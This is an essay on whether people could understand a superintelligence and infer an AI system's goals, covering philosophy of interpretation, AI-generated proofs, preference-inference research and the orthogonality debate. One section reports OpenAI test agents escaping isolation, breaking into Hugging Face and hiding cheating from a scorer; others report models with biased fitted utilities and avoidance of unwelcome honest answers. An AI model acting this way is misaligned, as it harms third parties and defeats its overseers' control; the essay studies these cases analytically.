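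Davidson then considers languages that we can only partly translate. Suppose a ketch sails past, and your friend says "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands.) He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from you. You can tell which only by assuming that he is right about most other things. Davidson argues that we can understand people only if we share a great many beliefs with them, so we could never find clear evidence that all their concepts differed from ours.

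If Davidson is right, the idea of a superintelligence with thoughts entirely foreign to us is incoherent. Today's language models are far from that anyway, since they learned from our writing. But his argument leaves room for a mind that shares most of our concepts and has some extra ones. Nagel designed his example of the nine-year-olds as a reply to Davidson. We can translate everything they say, but they can translate only some of what we say.

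Davidson's argument also concerns whether a creature's beliefs are true, but we can see that a machine is good at something without knowing what it believes, or whether it believes anything. For example, we know Deep Blue was good at chess because it beat Kasparov, even though it had no language to translate.

### Understanding it in time

Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand with unlimited time and notes, but someone who has to approve or stop an AI's plan needs to understand it before the deadline.

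A person who can follow every step of a program may still be unable to work through it by hand in a lifetime. Suppose a language model has a trillion adjustable numbers and must do one multiplication and one addition with each of them to produce one word fragment. A person who did one of these operations every second, without sleeping, would need about 63,000 years to produce the first fragment.

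Reading the finished work is much faster, but it can still take too long. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts about 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). As an illustration, if each manuscript were 30 pages long and a careful reader could check 5 pages a day, one reader would need six days for a single manuscript and about 12 years, without a day off, for all 21,660 pages. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

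A team of 120 readers could read all the papers in 36 days, if it included the right specialists. Dividing the reading works for mathematics because each paper more or less stands alone. It would work less well for a plan whose parts depend on each other, since someone would have to understand how they fit together. Meanwhile, more work would arrive. Less than three weeks after the October release, OpenAI announced three further results, one with a proof of 1,147 pages. At 5 pages a day, one reader would need over seven months to read that proof.

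So even if Deutsch is right that we can eventually understand anything, we could still fail to understand a superintelligence when we needed to. We might also have no trouble following an AI's plan for an electricity grid, even if McGinn is right that humans can't understand consciousness.

### Four grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

Chess offers a direct test of whether people can learn ideas from a machine that plays better than they do. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas that people don't use but AlphaZero, a program trained without human games, does.

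Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that influenced its choice of moves, without specifying in advance which ideas to look for. To be kept, a pattern had to pass tests of usefulness and novelty. They tested whether it was useful by trying to teach it to another AI agent. To find new ideas, they compared the patterns in AlphaZero's games with those in human games and kept the ones that the human games didn't capture well.

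The students were four of the world's top grandmasters. They first solved chess positions without help. Then they had a fixed amount of time to study examples of each idea and some of the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, with no explanation in words. When they tried more positions afterwards, all four did better than before.

This is good evidence that superhuman knowledge isn't necessarily beyond human reach. The players learned something from a system that no human can beat, and did so in a limited time. But there were only four of them, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of position.

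The method also favoured ideas that people could learn, because Schut and colleagues discarded any they couldn't teach to another AI agent. AlphaZero may have other ideas that are much harder to pass on. The grandmasters learned a few of its ideas but did not learn to play like it, and they began with years of chess knowledge that almost nobody else has.

### What mathematicians made of the manuscripts

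Mathematics has an unusual advantage over other subjects because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. Someone writes out the theorem and every step of its proof in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones.

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, mathematicians have to read the manuscripts, and many have found this difficult. According to a colleague in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one senior mathematician found the paper on a favourite problem of his so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Bad writing could explain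 this just as well as deep ideas, and OpenAI itself described the manuscripts as raw research data.

Some of the results were also wrong. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that human checking could take years. At the end of November, many of the results without a Lean proof had still not been verified.

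Mathematicians can start using a result before they understand it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had helped him avoid some technical difficulties in his own work. He said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, which mathematicians had not yet checked. 72news.ru (2026) relayed his comments from the *Financial Times*.

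A Lean proof can also give people false confidence that they understand a result. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, as a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for computers to check. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two didn't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Before the mismatch was found, someone could have studied the paper carefully and wrongly believed they were learning why the checked proof worked.

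### Seventeen million lines, then 76,000

A later proof shows the gap between checking and understanding even more clearly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take 46 years to read at a thousand lines a day.

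The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They based this on several checks. Number theorists and Lean experts had already confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly in Lean. Dozens of people had run the code without errors. Two separate tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic. The communities ended by saying that they looked forward to the work of explaining the proof's new ideas.

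None of this required anyone to understand the proof, but people did have to understand the statement it proved, which is short. That requirement makes the method hard to use elsewhere. To check an AI's economic plan in the same way, a government would first have to write down exactly what counts as a good result, and Conitzer's ants couldn't have done that for a world with antifungal drugs in it.

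Progress towards understanding the proof has been quick so far. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, so more than 99% of the original had been unnecessary. By then Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had begun to turn the proof into ordinary mathematics. He describes his 265-page draft on the page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but the inequality rests on thirteen further assumptions that the draft doesn't prove.

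Other accounts are more complete and much longer. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions one of 1,687 pages and another of 1,155. AI did much of the writing, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full when that report appeared. At 5 pages a day, the shorter one would take about 33 weeks to read. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offers a much shorter derivation but leaves one essential estimate unproved.

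AI has thus helped people understand the proof as well as find it. If a superintelligence could also simplify and explain its own work, we could understand more of it in time for it to be useful. People would still need a way to check that the simple version was faithful. Sernau's team could do that because Lean confirmed that both versions prove the same theorems, but no such tool exists for an explanation in plain English.

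The proof provides little evidence about cognitive closure. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called it largely a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. Mathematicians had had the proof for twelve days when Holtz's paper appeared. A proof that the best mathematicians still could not understand after decades of study and expert teaching would be much stronger evidence of a permanent limit.

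## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Someone could follow every step of an AI system's plan and still not know what the system is trying to achieve. Unlike Deep Blue's goal, a language model's goals (if it has any) come from training, so people have to infer them, and the easiest evidence to collect is the model's behavior.

People constantly infer each other's goals from behaviour, and they are good at it. It is less clear whether their methods would work on a non-human mind.

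### How people read minds

One method, which philosophers call simulation, is to use yourself as a model of the agent. For example, you see a man sprinting towards a bus as its doors close, imagine being in his place, and conclude that he wants to catch it.

In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Both the students who agreed and those who refused thought most others would make the same choice they had, so they seem to have started from their own reaction when predicting other people's.

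Simulation works well enough among humans because we have similar bodies, needs and emotions, and even make similar mistakes. When we simulate another mind, we assume it would respond to a situation roughly as ours would, which can be wrong even for closely related species. A chimpanzee baring its teeth may look as if it is smiling, but it is often afraid.

Daniel Dennett described another method, the intentional stance, most fully in his 1987 book of that name. You treat something as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given what it has seen, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then you predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. To infer a goal, you reason backwards from its behavior to what a rational agent would have to want in order to act that way.

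The intentional stance can work on things that don't have minds like ours. A club player can use it to predict correctly that Deep Blue won't give away its queen for nothing. Dennett thought it also works on people and animals because evolution favours creatures that mostly believe what is true and want what is good for them.

We can infer what an agent wants from its actions only if we already know what it believes and how rational it is. Suppose a woman walks out into the rain without an umbrella. She may enjoy getting wet, may not have known it was raining, or may have forgotten the umbrella. We would probably guess one of the last two, because we know few people like being soaked. We could also ask her. With an unfamiliar kind of mind, we wouldn't know which wants are common or which mistakes are likely.

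### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists have studied a formal version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which the task is to find the reward function behind an agent's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem and described all the reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal.

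Many different reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. One that always fits is zero everywhere, because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, all behaviour is equally good if nothing earns a reward. Other candidates are more realistic. A driver who always takes the motorway may want the fastest route, the smoothest road or a stop at a particular café. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by looking for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes zero everywhere, but the function it selects isn't necessarily the one the driver has.

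Ng and Russell also assumed that the agent acts perfectly on its goal, which people don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent with two parts, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is whatever turns the agent's goal into actions, including all its biases and mistakes. Together they produce the agent's behaviour, $\pi$:

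$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the agent's policy, $\pi$. Any reward function can fit $\pi$ if the planner is strange enough. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the same actions whatever the agent wanted.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as Legg and Hutter do, by the length of the shortest program that describes something. They show that three absurd explanations are always among the simplest:

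- The agent wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- At every moment, the agent wants to do exactly what it is doing.
- At every moment, the agent wants to avoid exactly what it is doing, and always fails.

The proof is that anyone with a complete explanation can use it to work out the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each absurd explanation is that description plus a few extra lines, so no other explanation can be much shorter.

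Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't even let us distinguish their goal from its opposite. If we put minus signs in front of both the goal and the planner in the correct explanation, it describes a person who wants the reverse of what they actually want and pursues it as badly as possible. This person would behave in exactly the same way, and the two minus signs make the explanation hardly any longer.

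Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to include the size of every human bias. As an example of a bias, they mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. They haven't proved the conjecture, but their main result doesn't need it, because even without it simplicity gives no reason to prefer the correct explanation to the absurd ones. If the conjecture is true, simplicity favours the absurd ones.

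More observation wouldn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation in its environment. Yet people do infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake, which they didn't learn from observation alone. When someone touches a hot stove and screams, nobody seriously thinks they wanted to be burned. These assumptions are reliable for people because they are about people, and no one has shown that they hold for AI.

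### Left nine times out of ten

A small example shows why this matters in practice. An agent repeatedly chooses between two boxes and takes the left one 9 times in 10. A common model of imperfect choice gives the probability of choosing left as

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b \cdot d}}$$

Here $d$ is how much more the agent values the left box than the right, and $b$ is how reliably it acts on its values. At $b = 0$ it chooses at random. A probability of 90% requires $b \cdot d$ to be about 2.2, but any values of $b$ and $d$ with that product give the same probability.

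| Explanation | d | b |
|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for left, followed carelessly | 22 | 0.1 |
| Weak preference for left, followed carefully | 0.22 | 10 |
| Preference for right, followed perversely | −2.2 | −1 |

A million more choices would reveal the product to within about 0.01 and still reveal nothing about $d$ or $b$ separately.

People sometimes behave like the perverse agent, though it may sound like a trick of the notation. A walker who badly wants to get home can walk steadily away from it if he is holding the map upside down.

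The three agents would act differently from one another if a developer upgraded their planning to $b = 10$ and left their goals alone. The first would take the left box almost every time, the second would still take it 90% of the time, and the third would switch to taking the right box almost every time. Someone who had only watched them before the upgrade could not have predicted which of these would happen. Likewise, someone who had only watched an AI system could not predict how a successor with similar goals and better planning would act.

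### How much further evidence can settle

An obvious reply is that the observer can change the choice. If the observer adds a prize to the right-hand box that is worth 1 to the agent, $d$ falls by 1. The first agent then takes the left box 89% of the time, almost as often as before. The second takes it less than once in a thousand choices, and the third takes it 96% of the time. This one change distinguishes three explanations that a million repetitions of the original choice couldn't.

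However, this works only because we assumed that the agent likes the prize. An ordinary agent with $d = 2.2$ and $b = 1$ that *disliked* the prize just as much would also take the left box 96% of the time. The experiment also measures the preference in prizes, so we learn whether the left box is worth 22 prizes or about a fifth of one, but not how much the agent cares about prizes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that watching a perfectly rational agent in a wide enough range of environments would resolve most of the ambiguity about its goal, but they argue that this may not work when we also don't know how rational the agent is.

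Knowing an agent's constraints also helps in inferring what it wants. A choice made in a tenth of a second is more likely to be careless. Developers know how much computing an AI system used and what information it received, so they can rule out explanations of its behavior that require more of either.

Researchers can also try to measure beliefs separately. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a language model how likely it thinks various possibilities are, record what it decides, and calculate how bad each kind of mistake would have to be for those decisions to make sense. Suppose a model recommends treating patients whenever it puts the chance of a disease above 20%. If it acts rationally on that estimate, it counts a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Measuring beliefs this way removes one of the unknowns,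 provided the model acts on the probabilities it reports.

Knowing how an agent was trained narrows the candidates further. A chess program trained only to win is unlikely to have the goal of losing bishops. But agents with different goals can earn the same score in training. If people reward a model for answers they like, a model whose goal is to help them and one whose goal is to get their approval will both do well. The two will give the same answers as long as people can tell which answers are helpful, but different ones when an unhelpful answer looks better than a helpful one.

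Dennett might say that there is sometimes no fact about which goal is real. He accepted that two interpretations of a person's beliefs could fit equally well, with nothing deeper to decide between them. That may be right when both interpretations predict the same behavior in every situation. It doesn't apply to the three agents with the boxes or to the two models, because in each case the candidate interpretations predict different behavior in situations that haven't happened yet.

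All this evidence allows good predictions about situations like the ones people have already tested. If a model behaves well in 1,000 randomly chosen situations, its developers can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 situations of the same kind. The calculation doesn't apply to situations of a different kind. With a superintelligence, the most worrying of these is a real opportunity to do something people couldn't undo, which nobody can safely stage as a test. Developers can simulate such an opportunity, but then they have to assume the system would behave the same way in a real one.

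### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers have tried to infer the preferences of actual language models, which are in one way much easier to study than people. A person asked the same question a thousand times would get bored or remember earlier answers, but researchers can ask a fresh copy of a model each time, with no memory of the previous answers.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders.

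They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would explain the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average $\mu$ with a spread $\sigma$, and the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the fraction into a probability, so that 0 gives 50% and 1.28 gives 90%. The two-box problem remains, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The choices therefore show how a model ranks outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not the absolute strength of its preferences.

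The larger models had surprisingly orderly preferences. If a model prefers A to B and B to C but also C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and no set of utilities can describe them. If a model chose at random, any three options would have a 25% chance of forming a cycle. For the largest models, the chance was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

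Some of the preferences were disturbing. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these exchange rates, which GPT-4o had not stated itself, from curves in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people. If the curves for both countries are equally steep, the utility gap between one American life and one Japanese life is as large as the gap between saving 10 people and saving 100 from the same country. A moderate difference in how the model ranks two sentences can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate.

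Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in AI in a meaningful sense. The orderliness of the models' answers is evidence that they aren't random, but a model that had only learned from its training text which outcomes people tend to prefer would also give orderly answers. Larger models also had utilities more similar to one another, which the researchers suspect comes from training on much of the same text.

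### Same model, different job

The main criticism of this kind of research is that models' answers depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg) found that the way earlier studies presented the options had distorted their results, and that models' answers were highly sensitive to the prompt. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) tested whether surveys of a model's cultural values measure the model or the design of the survey, and concluded that current surveys have significant limitations.

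Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions and changed the labels on the options. They also put the questions after long software-engineering tasks. The rankings stayed much the same in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

They also noticed that when a model had no clear preference, it often chose the same letter, "A" or "B", regardless of which outcome came first. They interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference, and their utilities predicted other choices much better when they counted these cases as ties. That supports their interpretation, but we would also expect this improvement if a bias toward one letter determined the answer whenever the outcomes didn't.

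Their rewordings, however, kept the same basic question, which describes two states of the world without explaining what happens to the people in the option not chosen. A model asked to compare "one person is saved" with "five people are saved" might treat them as two separate news items. When an independent tester spelled out what would be lost with each choice, GPT-4o showed much weaker preferences between nations and between religions. The sizes of the exchange rates are therefore less trustworthy than the general order of the rankings.

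The task a model is doing when it states a preference may affect its answer more than the wording of the question does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes tests in which models stated which of two countries they preferred while writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay, or with no particular setting. Changing the setting shifted the preferences far more than paraphrasing did. The paraphrasing test used 63,000 answers for each wording from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. People also write differently for a newspaper and for Reddit, but we assume that their opinions stay the same. Researchers are trying to find out whether a language model also has one set of opinions behind its different answers.

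### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

A model gives up nothing by answering "A" to a question about its preferences. We usually judge how much people want something by what they will do to get it, so several researchers have looked for models' preferences in their behaviour.

*Do LLMs have desires*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment with seven models. The researchers first repeated the paired choices and found similar preferences, including some of the disturbing ones. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as persuasive essays and translations from Chinese, and told them that good work would bring about an outcome. The model had ranked this outcome in either its top third or its bottom third. Three AI judges compared the results.

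None of the models did reliably better work for the outcomes it preferred, on any of the four tasks. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. Telling the models to try harder improved their writing, so they weren't already at their limit. They had also understood that the outcomes were part of the task, because they did worse when good work would supposedly fund something harmful, such as bioweapons research.

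The researchers conclude that paired choices don't identify the kind of desires that motivate people. Their results do show that a utility fitted to one kind of behaviour may fail to predict another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites similar earlier work in which models often endorsed one position and acted inconsistently with it. But lack of extra effort isn't proof that a preference is absent. A good surgeon operates as carefully on a patient she dislikes as on a friend, and developers train models to do good work for everyone. The models may also have detected that no lives were really at stake, although the researchers saw few signs of this in the models' written reasoning.

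Preferences are easier to find when the choice has consequences for the model's own work. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry them out. The models chose shorter tasks when faced with tedious work such as alphabetising. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, even if those answers would have helped. They also preferred tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write when left to write freely, a preference Wang and colleagues call "leisure"-seeking. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

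These results are better evidence of stable tendencies than answers to hypothetical questions are, but words like "leisure" imply more than the data support. A person who keeps choosing work that resembles their hobby probably enjoys it. A model might make the same choices without enjoying the work, because training has made that kind of text more likely. Both explanations fit the choices, and we favor enjoyment because it would explain the same choices in us.

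### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion.

The obvious motive was to steal the answers to the test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first explained the incident this way. The intentional stance suggests the same motive, and so does simulation, since a student who breaks into a teacher's office the night before an exam is probably after the answers.

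Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work, including their chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked.

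Their beliefs explain why. Many of them had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got those answers and fail them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, that belief was wrong. An agent that already has the answer but expects to fail anyway has little reason to steal it and good reason to learn about the scorer. An observer who didn't know about this belief would have inferred the wrong motive from the intrusion.

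The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Nearly all had more than one reason for joining. 97 joined at least partly to get information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 at least partly to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the AI had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

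These percentages are rough because METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful. The general conclusion is better supported than the numbers because it also fits what the agents already had and what they had spent the previous days working on. But it depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which doesn't always accurately reflect why a model acts.

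The records also ruled out the more innocent explanation that the agents thought they had permission. In the sample METR checked, agents often wrote that what they were doing was not an intended part of the task. Many tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. It would be hard to distinguish these two motives from the agents' behavior alone.

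But learning about the scorer was only an instrumental goal. Some agents knowingly gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which counts against the simplest guess about the final goal, that each agent wanted a passing score for itself. They may have wanted the whole group to succeed. Or they may have had no such goal and just tended to join whatever project was under way, since METR found that many agents took on work without thinking much about whether it would help them.

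Testing the agents in new situations could narrow down what they want. Developers could rerun the same models in a sealed copy of the test, with tasks that are possible or with a clear statement that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents then stopped looking for the scorer, that would support METR's account of their motive. Developers could distinguish between the possible final goals by giving an agent a chance to pass its own task in a way that harms the group. METR has called on AI companies to investigate which "motives" were behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives.

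## Whether training on human text gives AI humanlike goals

If an AI system's behaviour isn't enough to show what its goals are, knowing how developers made it may help. Language models learn first from human writing and then from rewards. They could pick up goals much like ours from the writing, but the rewards could also give them goals that no person has ever had.

### Any goal, in principle

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a very intelligent being need not want sensible things, and that people easily assume it would because they know only human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds. An artificial mind might have nothing in common with either. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make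 as many paperclips as possible.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He says "more or less" to allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would soon stop being intelligent.

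*Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version. It starts with the example of AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that tops the Legg-Hutter scale and could have essentially any goal. It then argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly.

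The orthogonality thesis is only about which goals a superintelligence could have. We can't infer from it which goals are likely. A pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack is nearly always in the same order because the factory packs it that way. Bostrom also says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence a goal of our choice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for treating the claim that hostile AI is possible as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. That criticism is fair against anyone who relies on the thesis alone, because the likelihood depends on how developers train AI.

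Bostrom thought goals could be predictable even if the thesis is true. He suggested, for example, that a mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. A language model isn't a copy of a brain, but it learns from the writing of a huge number of people and may inherit something from them.

### Could it think its way out of a bad goal?

Many people suspect that a superintelligence would reject a goal like making paperclips as pointless. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, writing in *Arab News*, thinks that intelligent people tend to favour kindness and suggests that the highest intelligence might too. Even if he is right about people, the link between intelligence and kindness might depend on something else that people share, such as a childhood spent among others.

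Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a more careful objection. They reduce the usual argument for catastrophic risk to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, which includes everything human minds can do. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal well. People can also reconsider their goals. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could decide on reflection to live differently, so a system with greater abilities than ours should be able to do so too. If both premises are about general intelligence, they say, the second needs very substantial new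 arguments. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it's unclear why such a system would be dangerous. AlphaZero, for example, is superhuman at chess, but all it does is choose moves within the game.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A system that could outplan humanity in every field would be dangerous whatever else it could or couldn't do. He accepts that such a system could think about ethics. But a paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead could compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce. Preserving ecosystems would produce fewer, so it would keep its old goal.

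Häggström describes one case in which a paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts a new goal, and promises a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees because doing so leads to more paperclips.

This answers the charge that the argument confuses two kinds of intelligence. A successful con man understands honesty well and uses that understanding to cheat people. But Häggström assumes an agent with one clear final goal. When a colleague suggested that the machine might come to see ecosystems as more worthwhile, he replied that paperclips would then never have been its real final goal. That makes his claim true by definition and leaves open whether real systems will have such fixed goals. He thinks people change their aims partly because they don't know what their final goals are,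 if they have any. If AI systems are like us in this respect, thinking about their goals could change those goals, for better or worse.

*The Domain of Orthogonality* raises the possibility that moral truths exist and motivate anyone who grasps them, which would make many combinations of intelligence and goals impossible. Bostrom answers that a system might plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp such truths. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

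### What evolution selected for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks present methods will probably give AI bad goals. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) claims that superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, defend this claim at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

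They point out that training rewards behaviour without checking the goal behind it, so developers get a system that does well in training but has goals they didn't choose. Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more surviving offspring. It produced people who wanted sex, sweet food and the respect of their neighbours, all of which used to lead to offspring. They didn't want to spread their genes, since nobody knew genes existed. Now that contraception is available, many people have plenty of sex and no children.

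Yudkowsky and Soares also use the example of food. Our ancestors needed energy and came to like sweetness, and their descendants now buy sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. An observer who knew only what natural selection had favoured would have been unlikely to predict that. Similarly, an AI system trained to be helpful might come to want something that merely accompanied helpfulness in training. Once it had more options, it could pursue that thing without helping anybody.

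Some critics reply that people have served evolution's "goal" very well. The human population has grown from a few million before farming to more than 8 billion. But fertility has fallen below the replacement level in more than half of all countries, so this reply looks weaker today than it would have in 1960.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made a better objection in 2023. Evolution selects genes, and genes only build a brain and its basic likes and dislikes. Each brain then learns most of what it wants during its own lifetime. A modern couple using contraception learned their goals in the modern world, not on the ancient savannah. Developers, by contrast, directly adjust the network that will later act, which is more like bringing up a child than like evolution. Parents pass on many of their values by bringing up a child, but not all of them.

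Another objection seems even stronger. Evolution couldn't have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model learns what "helpful" and "honest" mean before it receives its first reward, so training can use the right concepts. But the model has also learned what approval and high scores are, and a model that wanted those instead could earn the same rewards.

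Developers can also test a system during training and correct it, which evolution could not do. But they can only correct faults they notice, and a system with the wrong goal may show none until its situation changes.

Evolution is therefore an example of a selection process producing minds that pursue something other than what it selected for. But it is only one example, and it differed from AI training in important ways, so we can't conclude from it that the same result is "very likely" for AI.

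### A model full of characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic expect AI to have more familiar goals. Their argument starts with pretraining. To continue a story about a man who wants the same job as his friend, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. After training on enough text, it can produce a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and robots.

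Developers then train the model on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, this training mostly determines the Assistant's character. Rewarding an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. If they are right, we can predict a good deal about an AI system by asking what a person with its character would do.

Some of Claude's odd behavior fits this account. When a user asks why humans crave sugar, Claude may write about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie, a claim that training is unlikely to have rewarded.

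In another test, researchers wrote the beginning of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including words about hiding a secret goal. The model continued that its goal was making paperclips, which is philosophers' standard example of an inhuman goal. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded any such goal. More probably, the model was imitating human writing about AI systems that want to make paperclips.

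Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses findings like these in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He says the pessimistic argument assumes an AI focused on a single narrow goal, whereas real models have inherited many humanlike motives from pretraining. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* similarly argues that developers no longer have to write human values into a machine, because models absorb values from human text.

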